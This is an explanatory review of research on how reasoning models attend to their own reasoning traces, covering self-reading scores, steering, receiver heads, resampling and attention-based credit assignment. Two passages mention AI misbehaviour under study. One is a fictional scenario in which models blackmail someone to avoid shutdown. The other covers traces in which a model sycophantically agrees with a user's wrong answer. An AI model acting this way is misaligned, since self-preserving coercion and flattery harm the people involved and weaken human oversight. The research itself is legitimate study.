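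To see whether the pattern goes with correct answers, three people judged solutions from R1-Llama-8B. A solution counted as disputed unless all three agreed:

| Sample | Correct, orderly | Correct, not orderly | Incorrect, orderly | Incorrect, not orderly | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random solutions | 159 | 12 | 3 | 23 | 3 |
| 50 correct and 50 incorrect | 48 | 2 | 4 | 46 | 0 |

With disputed cases excluded, 93% of correct solutions in the random sample had the orderly pattern, compared with 12% of incorrect ones. In the balanced sample, the figures were 96% and 8%. A disorderly pattern is weaker evidence of a mistake than these percentages suggest, because correct solutions are much more common than incorrect ones. In the random sample, 12 of the 35 solutions with a disorderly pattern were correct.

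The paper doesn't say whether the annotators knew which answers were correct. Judging whether a noisy attention map is "orderly" is subjective, and annotators who knew an answer was wrong may have been more likely to call its map disorderly. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole association, but the association's true size is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues interpret orderly attention as a sign of internal certainty, meaning that the model has committed to one line of reasoning and follows it. But problem difficulty alone could explain why orderly attention is associated with correct answers. Hard problems tend to lead to long traces with abandoned attempts, and such traces are both more likely to be wrong and harder to follow in order.

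### Scoring how orderly the attention is

The researchers replaced visual judgement with a set of self-reading quality scores. One of them measures how closely the centroid follows the diagonal:

$$SRQ_{\text{diag}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{(y_1 - x_1)^2 + \cdots + (y_A - x_A)^2}{A}}$$

Here $A$ is the number of answer tokens, $x_i$ is how far through the answer token $i$ lies, and $y_i$ is its attention centroid in the trace, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 1 if every answer token attends, on average, to the point in the trace that matches its own position in the answer. For example, a token halfway through the answer would attend, on average, to the middle of the trace.

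For a four-token answer with tokens at positions 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, centroids of 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.9 give a score of 0.91. Attention spread evenly over the trace would put all four centroids at 0.5 and still score 0.69, or about 0.71 for a long answer. A score of 0.7 can therefore come from attention that doesn't follow the trace. A second score, the correlation between token position and centroid, helps to detect such cases because a constant centroid can't correlate with position. A third score tests for forward movement within short stretches of the answer.

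Other scores depend on the content of the trace. Language models such as GPT-5 label parts of each trace as good (such as correct intermediate steps) or bad (such as wrong calculations), and the score rises when answer tokens attend to the good parts. A trace that goes wrong contains more bad parts to attend to, so these scores partly measure whether the reasoning was correct, regardless of how answer tokens attend to it.

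### Steering towards orderly attention

Chen and colleagues then tried to improve answers with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model writes. To compute this vector, they collected 875 correct and 875 incorrect solutions and kept the 80% of correct ones with the highest self-reading scores and the 80% of incorrect ones with the lowest. They then subtracted the average activations of the incorrect group from those of the correct group.

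Across GSM8K, MATH-500 and another set of word problems, self-reading steering raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The largest gain was for R1-Llama-8B on GSM8K, from 85.8% to 88.4%. However, the two groups of solutions differ in correctness as well as reading pattern, so the vector may simply point from wrong solutions towards right ones. Ordinary steering, which uses randomly chosen correct and incorrect solutions, reached 87.5% in the same setting, 0.9 points below the self-reading version. The self-reading version did better in all 27 such comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

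Even this smaller gain could come from using separate vectors for the trace and the answer, since ordinary steering used one vector for the whole response. A fair control would also use separate vectors but build them from randomly chosen solutions. A more direct test of the theory would build the vector by contrasting correct solutions that have orderly attention with correct solutions that don't.

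In one experiment, the researchers steered only the answer, not the trace. Accuracy for R1-Llama-8B on GSM8K rose from 85.8% to 86.6%, or about 11 more problems out of roughly 1,300. This experiment comes closest to testing whether better reading of a finished trace helps, but the gain is small enough that it could be chance. The researchers also report that steering slightly raised the model's confidence, but this doesn't establish that attention became more orderly, which the theory depends on.

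Models may not avoid many wrong answers by reading their traces better. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked the trace and the answer separately for the same model and benchmark. Both were wrong in 15.6% of responses, while a correct trace led to a wrong answer in only 0.7%. About 96% of wrong answers therefore followed an incorrect trace. If the same holds for the solutions that the annotators judged, disorderly attention during the answer can't have caused most of the mistakes it accompanied.

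### Copying as a rival explanation

Suppose the trace in the crates example reads "12 × 7 = 84, and with 5 broken that leaves 79", and the answer reads "Seven crates hold 84 bottles. After 5 break, 79 remain." To restate the trace, the model has to attend to 84 first and 79 later. This produces a diagonal attention pattern even if the model does no reasoning while it writes the answer.

The way R1 models were trained gives good reason to expect this kind of retelling. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, for some of the model's early training examples, its developers had a language model turn each reasoning trace into a readable solution. They instructed it to stay faithful to the trace, add no reasoning steps and not try to solve the question itself. The three models in *From Reasoning to Answer* then learned from R1's outputs.

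Copying also accounts for the finer details of the plots. The diagonal would stop at "wait" because a complete solution often ends there, and the answer only has to copy one. Parallel lines would appear when the trace contains the same steps twice, since the model can copy the next sentence from either version. A trace full of abandoned attempts has no single sequence of steps to copy, so attention would tend to be disorderly for wrong solutions.

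*ATTNPO* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that certain heads in R1-Qwen-1.5B attend to essential steps and ignore redundant ones while the model writes its final answer. Such heads wouldn't rule out copying, because a model that only summarised its reasoning trace would also need them to leave out redundant steps.

The main evidence in *From Reasoning to Answer* that reasoning-focus heads aren't copying is that they overlap very little with the top ten induction heads or the top ten retrieval heads, which copy passages from long texts. But the standard tests for these heads are based on exact repetition, so they may miss heads that paraphrase. The researchers detected induction heads with prompts such as "one two three one two three". *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out the same limitation in the usual retrieval score.

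Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified "concept induction heads" in four models of about 7 billion parameters. An ordinary induction head attends to the next token it will copy, while a concept induction head tends to attend to the end of a whole word and copies its meaning. The two groups hardly overlapped. When the researchers disabled 32 ordinary induction heads in Llama-2-7B, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Reasoning-focus heads could also be copying the meaning of steps in a trace, and comparing them with heads that copy word for word would not reveal this.

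### What happens when the trace is wrong

When a trace and its answer agree, we can't tell whether the model copied the answer from the trace or decided on it while answering. Researchers can test this by changing the trace. If the model only copies, its answer should match the altered trace.

Phan and colleagues inserted a wrong calculation at the start of the trace and let the model continue. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers inserted 3 + 4 = 6, and R1-Qwen-32B continued the trace and concluded that she earns $20. After the trace ended, the model wrote that 3 + 4 = 7 and that nine eggs remain, and gave the correct answer of $18 without mentioning the mistake.

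This happened often. The table gives the share of GSM8K responses in which the trace was wrong but the answer was right:

| Model | Unaltered trace | Error inserted | Error inserted, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 1.9% | 55.1% | 41.4% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 0.5% | 77.4% | 62.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.5% | 74.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

Plain copying can't explain these results, because the trace's conclusion didn't contain the correct result. Memorised answers probably can't either, because the R1 models recovered in more than 68% of cases on newly written problems. In the last column, the models wrote the answer without access to the question, so they had to take the numbers from the trace and couldn't have ignored it and solved the question again. The drop from the middle column to the last suggests the question helps in some cases.

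Phan and colleagues attribute the recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. They found a direction in the models' activations that separates recoveries from ordinary answers, and adding that direction to the activations made the models somewhat better at finding mistakes in other texts. In the ducks example, though, the model may only be restating each step and redoing the arithmetic as it goes, without noticing that the trace was wrong.

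In that case the model does some real computation as it writes the answer. Attention could still move along the same diagonal, because the model takes its inputs from the trace in the original order. The diagonal would look the same whether the model copied the sums or recalculated them. However, the inserted errors were simple arithmetic mistakes generated by GPT-5. In unaltered runs the models hardly ever recovered from a wrong trace, perhaps because their own mistakes are usually harder to fix by redoing a sum.

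In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to the end of reasoning traces for multiple-choice questions. The sentence announced a different choice without giving a reason. They then either made the model answer immediately or let it write an explanation first. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Llama-8B adopted the added choice 72% of the time when it answered immediately and 41% of the time when it explained first. For R1-Qwen-7B, the figures were 77% and 23%.

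These models often copy a stated conclusion, but writing out an explanation can change the result. Both models followed the false conclusion more often on easier factual questions, in 75–86% of cases even with an explanation. A model that rejected the false conclusion didn't necessarily ignore the trace, since everything before the added sentence still supported the original choice.

A model can also depart from its trace by going back to the original input. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tests models that reason about images. When the final answer differed from the one in the trace, the model had typically restarted the task after the trace and answered from the image. In such cases we would expect attention to shift from the trace to the input, and the diagonal to weaken.

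Chen and colleagues describe a case that partly fits the copying explanation. R1-Llama-8B had to work out how many cubes a boy has, and its long trace switched between 22 and 35 before settling on 35, which they count as correct. The written answer was wrong because it returned to an interpretation of the question that the trace had rejected. The attention centroid did not drift forward but jumped around within one region. The diagonal was therefore missing when the answer did not retell the trace's conclusion, as the copying explanation predicts, though the clutter in the trace might also explain this.

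The two studies that altered the traces did not record attention, and the two attention studies did not disable the reasoning-focus heads. A more informative experiment would combine these methods by inserting an error that the model usually corrects, then disabling the reasoning-focus heads while it writes the answer. Disabling the same number of other middle-layer heads would serve as a control. If the model lost the order of the steps but still reached the right result, the reasoning-focus heads would mainly help it restate the reasoning. If it kept the order but began repeating the inserted error, they would be contributing to the calculation.

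## Reasoning sentences that later steps keep attending to

Later reasoning tokens attend to earlier ones before the model starts its answer. *Thought Anchors* measures this attention sentence by sentence and compares it with the results of interventions on the same traces. This comparison is a fairly direct test of whether the sentences a model keeps attending to are the ones its later reasoning depends on.

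The researchers ran R1-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 competition-style maths problems and picked 10 that it solved 25–75% of the time. They kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each of these 10 problems. The 20 traces average 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types by function. The most common were active computation (33%), fact retrieval (20%), plan generation (16%) and uncertainty management (14%), which includes backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake".

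### From token weights to receiver heads

For each head $h$, the researchers average the attention weights between every pair of sentences. If sentence $s_i$ has 20 tokens and an earlier sentence $s_j$ has 10, they average 200 weights:

$$B^{(h)}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{|s_i|\,|s_j|}\sum_{t\in s_i}\sum_{u\in s_j} A^{(h)}_{t,u}$$

This gives a matrix with one row and one column per sentence. Averaging down each column gives $v_j$, the attention that sentence $j$ receives from later sentences. The average leaves out pairs fewer than four sentences apart, because a sentence usually continues the one before it, and attention between neighbours would hide the sentences that the model attends to much later.

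For most heads, $v_j$ varies little over the trace, but for some it has a few tall spikes. The researchers measure this with kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for most of the variation:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j-\bar v)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j-\bar v)^2\right)^2}$$

Suppose a trace has 100 sentences, and a head gives one of them extra attention and treats the other 99 alike. The head's kurtosis is then 98. It would be about 8 if ten sentences shared the extra attention equally, and 1 if fifty did. Receiver heads are the heads with the highest kurtosis, averaged over the traces.

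The same heads tend to be receiver heads across different problems. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half. The top 16 heads also tend to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their scores. But the average correlation for randomly selected heads is 0.45, so much of this agreement comes from factors that affect heads in general, such as a sentence's position or length.

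Kurtosis measures only the shape of a head's attention, so dividing every $v_j$ by 1,000 leaves the kurtosis unchanged. A head that gives 99% of its attention to the first token of the text can therefore still qualify because of how it spreads the remaining 1%.

The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found in this model could also produce some of the spikes. Receiver heads are most common in late layers, and the procedure in *Thought Anchors* does not remove sinks.

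Planning, uncertainty-management and self-checking sentences receive the most attention through receiver heads, and computation sentences receive little. Sentence length may contribute to this difference, because a sentence's score is the average attention to its tokens. If a head gives 0.05 of its attention to a sentence's full stop and none to its words, a five-token sentence such as "Let me check that." scores 0.01, while a 25-token calculation scores 0.002. Comparing sentences of similar length would show how much of the difference remains.

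### Forced answers and resampled traces

The first intervention interrupts the trace after a sentence and makes the model answer immediately. The researchers did this 100 times at every sentence. They compared the distributions of answers before and after each sentence using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Sentences doing active computation had the largest effect by this measure.

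Forced answering can miss the importance of early sentences. If the model can't answer until it has done a calculation near the end, every sentence before the calculation appears to have no effect, including the one that led the model to attempt it.

Resampling lets the model finish. The researchers generated 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, and compared the final answers. When the model rewrites a sentence, it often expresses the same idea again, which reveals little about whether the idea matters. They therefore kept only the continuations whose replacement sentence $T_i$ differed in meaning from the original $S_i$, according to a separate model that scores the similarity of sentences:

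$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$A$ is the final answer with the original sentence in place, and $A'$ is the answer without it. The paper calls this measure counterfactual importance. Planning and uncertainty-management sentences scored higher on it than computation and fact-retrieval sentences, and the same ordering appeared in R1-Llama-8B.

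Both rankings can be right. Suppose a weak model attempts the crates problem, with these invented success rates:

| Last sentence written | Correct if forced to answer now | Correct if allowed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 55% |
| "I'll find the total, then take off the broken ones." | 10% | 95% |
| "12 × 7 = 84." | 85% | 96% |
| "84 − 5 = 79." | 100% | 100% |

The multiplication has an effect of 75 percentage points when measured by forced answering but only one point when measured by resampling, because the model will almost certainly multiply correctly once it has the plan. The plan has no effect under forced answering and an effect of 40 points under resampling.

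The two methods therefore differ on where the model reasons. Forced answering finds the sentences after which the model can give the result, while resampling finds the ones that settle which result it will eventually reach. A high resampling score for the plan doesn't mean the model multiplied 12 by 7 there.

A low score also does not mean that a sentence is unnecessary to the trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that evaluates a logical formula and reaches the correct value from any point in its trace. Every step then scores zero, even one whose result the model needs.

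Du and colleagues found that in 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking mode on, the model was at every step more likely than not to end up with the correct answer. A model that reliably works out answers step by step would show the same pattern even if it had computed nothing at the start, so the finding doesn't establish their description of such problems as effectively solved before the response begins.

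### A pivot in one trace

One problem in *Thought Anchors* is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates 20, using four bits for each of the five digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count.

Resampled accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal. The model first states the answer, 19, at sentence 41. Forced answering does not detect the importance of sentence 13 because at that point the model has only proposed the conversion.

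In a summary of the paper, Bogdan and Macar list sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64 as examples that receive high attention from receiver heads. Sentence 20 is "Let me compute each term" and sentence 59 is "That seems correct". Sentence 13 isn't among these examples, though they say it is by far the most important in the trace. The attended sentences mark where the model starts or finishes a stage of its work, so they are useful for dividing up the trace, but the model made the choice that led to the right answer earlier, in sentence 13.

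### Suppressing attention to a sentence

The third method, suppression, uses attention knockout to hide one sentence from all later tokens, in every head and layer. The researchers measure how much the model's predictions change at each later token and average the changes by sentence. Suppression comes closer than resampling to measuring direct effects because the later text stays the same. In resampling, the model writes new text, so the measure includes everything that follows from the change.

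In the binary-digits trace, suppression linked the sentence that expresses doubt about the 20-bit answer (sentence 12) with the ones that state the conflicting result (sentence 43) and suggest an explanation (sentence 66). It also linked the decimal value (sentence 32) with the decision to recheck it (sentence 46) and the confirmation (sentence 59). These links make sense to a reader, but they come from a single trace.

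To compare the methods over all 20 traces, the researchers also used resampling to measure the effect of one sentence on another. They calculated how much more often a later sentence, or one with the same meaning, appears when the earlier one is present. In a problem about page numbers, for example, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. The rank correlations between the methods were:

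| Comparison | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and resampled effect on later sentences | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head score and suppression effect | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The relationships are consistent but weak. The first was positive in 18 of the 20 traces and the third in 19. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 means that, of two sentences from the same trace, the one with the higher receiver-head score also has the larger resampled effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

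The researchers consider the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Noise lowers correlations, so the true agreement is probably stronger. But if the methods measure different things, a modest correlation is only limited evidence that either works. The receiver-head comparison concerns effects on later sentences, which may differ from effects on the final answer.

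Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested suppression more directly. They used each method to rank earlier sentences by their importance to a later one, removed the top-ranked sentences, and measured how much less probable the later one became. Their own method, AttriCoT, scores each sentence by removing it from the text. The table shows results on grade-school word problems, where a higher number means that the ranking found more influential sentences:

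| Ranking method | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-14B | R1-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each sentence (AttriCoT) | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Suppressing attention to each sentence | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking a language model (best version) | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Changing attention in one layer (best version) | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

Suppression came second to AttriCoT in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and first in the other. AttriCoT has an advantage because its scores come from the same kind of removal that the test uses. The results are therefore good evidence that suppression finds sentences the later text depends on. They provide less evidence about attention weights, since Wei and colleagues didn't test receiver-head scores. Their method that used less compute, which altered attention in a single layer and estimated the effect on the output, did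 far worse than suppression.

They also noticed that the suppression method described in the paper takes the logarithm of each token's change, but the released code does not. The version without the logarithm did better for all four models.

### Position in the trace

An appendix to *Thought Anchors* explains that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score in two opposite ways. Each sentence gets a smaller share of attention when the trace contains more sentences that attract it. This lowers the scores of late sentences, because they always share attention with many others, while early sentences share it with few at first. But late sentences have only nearby sentences after them, which raises their scores because tokens attend more to recent text.

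There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel. The researchers looked for signs that position invalidated their findings and found none, but they corrected for it only by leaving out close neighbours. Position could explain part of the difference between sentence types, because some types tend to come early and others late. It could also produce some of the correlation between receiver-head scores and resampled effects, since both are averages over the sentences that follow. Comparing only sentences at similar positions would address both concerns.

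### Removing receiver heads

To test whether receiver heads affect the answer, the researchers disabled them and ran R1-Qwen-14B on 32 problems, 16 times each. As a control, they disabled the same number of other heads in each layer. Accuracy with all heads working was 64.1% (95% interval 56.0% to 72.1%).

| Heads disabled | Receiver heads | Control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 of 1,920 | 48.8% (39.3% to 58.3%) | 52.7% (43.0% to 62.5%) |
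| 512 of 1,920 | 27.7% (17.2% to 38.2%) | 37.3% (27.5% to 47.1%) |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 256 disabled, the gap between the two groups was 4 points, too small to interpret with intervals this wide. With 512 disabled, it was nearly 10 points. The intervals overlap, but both conditions used the same problems, and the difference was significant in a paired test ($p = 0.02$). Receiver heads were the majority in some late layers, so the control had to include some of them, which probably narrowed the gap.

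The result suggests that receiver heads are somewhat more important than other heads in the same layers, but the difference appeared only when the experiment disabled more than a quarter of the model's heads. The result also doesn't show that receiver heads are important because of their attention to a few key sentences. If more of the control heads were inactive to begin with, disabling receiver heads would do more damage regardless of what they attended to. A better control would use heads with outputs of similar size.

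### Comparison with models not trained to reason

If receiver heads support long reasoning, training a model to reason should strengthen them. The researchers gave the same traces to the base model, Qwen-14B, and compared the top 16 heads in each model. The highest-scoring sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. The researchers found no such difference when they repeated the comparison with R1-Llama-8B, and call the conclusion tenuous.

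A later result makes it look weaker still. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) identified receiver heads separately in R1-Qwen-7B and in Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model that had not been trained on R1-Qwen-7B's traces. Both models then read 128 traces written by R1-Qwen-7B. The two models' rankings of the sentences correlated at 0.70 on maths problems and 0.67 on general-knowledge questions. Training the smaller model on such traces raised these correlations only to 0.78 and 0.71.

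Most of the ranking therefore doesn't depend on learning to write long traces. Both models may be responding to how useful each sentence is for predicting the rest of the text, or simply to its position, length and punctuation.

### Which kinds of sentence matter

Later studies only partly support the finding that planning and backtracking matter most. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The original measure gave fairly similar scores to all types of sentence. One reason is that after an idea is removed, the model often expresses it again later in the resampled trace.

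They therefore kept only the continuations in which the idea never returned. With this stricter measure, planning sentences had more effect than other types, while statements about self-preservation had almost none. Planning thus matters beyond maths, but the original measure was not enough to detect this.

Du and colleagues object to KL divergence itself because it doesn't show whether a step moves the model towards or away from its final answer, and because it also rises when probability merely shifts from one wrong answer to another. They instead measured the change in the probability of reaching the trace's own final answer. They estimated this from 50 continuations per step and counted a step as consequential if they were confident that the probability had changed by more than 10 percentage points.

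Such steps were rare, about 2% in Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode and fewer with it. Testing every step separately produced many false positives. In a trace of 144 sentences, tests at the usual 5% level would flag about seven even if none had any effect, so a single spike in a plot of sentence importance may be due to chance.

Du and colleagues found that in correct responses with thinking mode on, uncertainty management and active computation were the steps most often consequential. *Thought Anchors* also found uncertainty management consequential, but active computation scored low there. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Du and colleagues used a much smaller model, counted how often a step's effect passed a threshold instead of averaging the effect, and divided traces at blank lines, so one step can contain both a plan and its calculation.

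A sentence's type is also a poor predictor of its individual importance. In one geometry trace, the model twice flagged a possible error. Rechecking the problem setup did not change the probability of its final answer, but questioning the coordinates of point A raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, instead defined a sentence as important if the model can't reach the correct answer without it. They cut each trace off at the point where it was sufficient for the answer, then deleted as many sentences as they could while the model still answered correctly. On average, 18–31% of the sentences remained, depending on the model and dataset. The necessary sentences included calculations such as "So remainder 3" but also "Let's compute vectors", and the removable ones were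 just as varied. An attempt to sort the necessary sentences by function was inconclusive.

Some traces may not contain a decisive sentence. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examines traces in which a model agrees with a user's wrong answer. At a high threshold for importance, 87% of these traces contained at least one anchor, usually early, compared with 13% of the traces that reached the correct answer. In most of the correct traces, the reasoning was spread over several steps that supported one another, and no single sentence was essential.

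## Changes in attention across decoding steps, and methods that use them

A receiver-head score averages the attention that a sentence gets over the rest of the trace, so it doesn't show at which steps the model attends to that sentence. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, followed attention token by token and found a rhythm, which they then used to train models. Other researchers have deleted the parts of a trace that get little attention, which should do little harm if those parts contribute little to the reasoning.

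### Local and global heads

Li and colleagues recorded attention in Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no instruction training, on GSM8K problems. For each head they computed how far back it looks on average over the response positions $\mathcal{R}$:

$$d^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{s=1}^{t} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,s}\,(t-s)$$

The heads with the shortest distances (for example, the lowest 30%) are local heads, and those with the longest are global heads. The attention maps were then averaged within each group.

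In the local map, attention stays close to the current token, but the distance it reaches back follows a sawtooth pattern. Within a stock phrase such as "by the way", each token attends to its neighbours. At the start of the next phrase, attention reaches further back, then shortens again. The global map has a few vertical stripes at tokens that many later positions attend to.

Two measures capture these patterns. Windowed average attention distance (WAAD) is how far back the local heads look from token $t$, with every distance capped at $W$:

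$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\bar{A}^{\text{loc}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

Future attention influence (FAI) is the average attention that token $s$ gets from the global heads at a set of later positions $\mathcal{T}(s)$:

$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}(s)}\bar{A}^{\text{glob}}_{t,s}$$

$W$ is 10. For the analysis, $\mathcal{T}(s)$ runs to the end of the response, and for training it covers the positions 10 to 100 tokens later.

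In the crates trace, "12 × 7 = 84, and with 5 broken that leaves 79", suppose the local heads at "broken" put 0.7 of their attention on "broken" itself, 0.2 on the 5 and 0.1 on "with". The WAAD is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. At "and", which starts a new phrase, suppose they put 0.4 on "and", 0.2 on the comma and 0.4 on a word in the question 30 tokens back. That distance is capped at 10, so the WAAD is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.2. If four later tokens count towards the FAI of 84, and their attention weights on it are 0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0, the FAI is the mean of those weights, 0.1.

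Neither formula excludes attention sinks. If the local heads at "and" gave that 0.4 to the first token of the text, the WAAD would still be 4.2, so a peak can also occur when the text contains nothing useful to these heads. Sinks also affect the grouping, because a head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token has one of the longest average distances. The global group may therefore contain many heads that contribute little.

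### The preplan-and-anchor pattern

Li and colleagues describe a recurring two-step pattern. The model first attends to tokens far back in the context to write an introductory token, which they call a preplan token. At the same position or soon after, it writes an anchor token with high FAI, which later tokens keep attending to. The conference summary of *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* describes preplan tokens as planners that set up a new reasoning step and anchor tokens as keeping the reasoning on track.

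To test the pattern, they compared the peaks of the two measures on 70 problems with what would happen by chance:

| Measure | Observed | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy at WAAD peaks | 0.361 | 0.239 |
| Receiver-head peaks that are also global-head peaks | 60.8% | 22.4% |
| FAI peaks at or just after a WAAD peak | 52.5% | 36.9% |

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, so the first row means that the model attends further back around points where several continuations are plausible. The second row compares two ways of finding tokens that attract later attention, so some agreement between them is unsurprising.

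The third row shows the rhythm itself. About 53% of anchors came at or just after a WAAD peak, compared with 37% expected by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 40% and 30%. The tendency is real but too weak to predict where in a trace the next anchor will come.

The timing is also open to question. A token's WAAD comes from the row of attention weights that the model uses to predict the next token, so a peak at "So" would mean that the model attends further back after writing "So", while it predicts what follows. Li and colleagues instead interpret the peak as the model attending further back in order to predict "So" itself.

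### Replacing anchor tokens

They also tested whether anchors affect the text that follows. At a chosen position, they forced the model to write each of its most likely tokens in turn, then let it continue by always picking the most probable token. They compared each continuation with the original using Jaccard similarity, the number of content words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Similarity averaged 0.534 after changes at high-FAI positions and 0.631 at low-FAI positions, and was lower for high-FAI positions in 87% of trials.

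Li and colleagues conclude that anchors causally govern how the model plans, but their experiment changes the written token, not the attention heads. It shows that later text depends more on some tokens than on others, but not that the heads that produce the FAI score mediate this dependence.

Two other differences between the positions could explain part of the gap. Anchors tend to occur near points of high uncertainty, where several continuations are plausible. After "by the", for example, any replacement for "way" is odd, and the model may then continue much as it would have anyway. High-FAI tokens also become more common towards the end of the response, where few words remain to compare. Changing one of five remaining content words gives a similarity of 4/6, or 0.67, while changing one of 50 gives 49/51, or 0.96. Comparing tokens with similar entropy at similar positions would be more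 convincing.

### Extra credit in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for maths, the model writes several responses to each problem and a program checks the answers. GRPO, a common method, gives response $i$ an advantage based on its reward $r_i$ compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in responses with a negative advantage. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it marks a key decision or is just a comma.

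Li and colleagues multiplied the advantage by 1.5 at selected tokens, which made both rewards and penalties larger there. One version selected the tokens where WAAD changes most sharply, and another selected the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI. A coupled version gave the bonus to the anchors, but when an anchor was predictable from the tokens just before it, the method moved part of its bonus back to the preplan token.

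The table shows accuracy in per cent. In Countdown, the model has to combine four given numbers to reach a target number. CrossThink-QA contains questions from many fields. The last two columns show averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown, 4B model | CrossThink-QA, 4B | Maths, 4B | Maths, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 48.0 | 37.1 | 39.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 47.8 | 37.1 | 39.6 |
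| High entropy | 57.7 | 48.0 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Preplan tokens | 59.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.3 |
| Anchor tokens | 60.4 | 49.6 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| Coupled | 63.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 43.2 |

Choosing high-entropy tokens, without using attention, gave about half of the gain on Countdown. On the maths benchmarks, choosing those tokens helped little, and choosing random ones helped hardly at all. The coupled version also beat the other published methods for assigning credit to tokens that were tested on the 8B model. The best of those, CAPO, reached 41.4%.

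Two further controls on the 8B model support the ranking. When the coupled method gave the bonus to the lowest-ranked 40% of tokens, accuracy fell to 32.5%, well below ordinary GRPO. When it gave the bonus to all tokens, accuracy was 39.8%, so larger updates alone don't explain the improvement.

It is less clear that the rhythm explains the gain. The method uses attention from the middle third of the layers, which gave the 4B model the 39.2% accuracy in the table. Accuracy was 36.4% with attention from the top third and 36.6% with attention from the bottom third, both below GRPO's 37.1%. Yet the link between WAAD peaks and anchors is weakest in the middle layers, where 51.7% of anchors fit the pattern, against 41.1% by chance. In the top layers, 56.9% fit, against 35.6% by chance. If the rhythm made the tokens worth training on, we would expect the top layers to work best. Perhaps the middle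 layers attend to a better selection of tokens for reasons unrelated to the rhythm.

Li and colleagues are more careful about this part of their work than about the replacement test. They say they don't treat attention maps as unbiased explanations or a complete causal account of reasoning, and that the method doesn't check whether any individual step is correct.

### Attention to the evidence during a trace

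WAAD and FAI don't measure what the attended tokens contain. The letter-counting task of Xue and colleagues makes the role of content easier to study, because the evidence is all letters at known positions. In the standard version, one target letter appears 22 times and the other 18, and the model must identify the more common one, either immediately or after writing a reasoning trace. Counting correctly requires giving every letter the same influence.

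They estimated the influence of each position from the model's answers:

$$y_t = b + \sum_{i} w_i\,x_{ti} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x_{ti}$ is +1 or −1 depending on which target letter came at position $i$ in trial $t$, $y_t$ is how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. The weight $w_i$ measures the influence of position $i$. Because the letters came in random order, these weights reflect a real effect of the letters on the answer.

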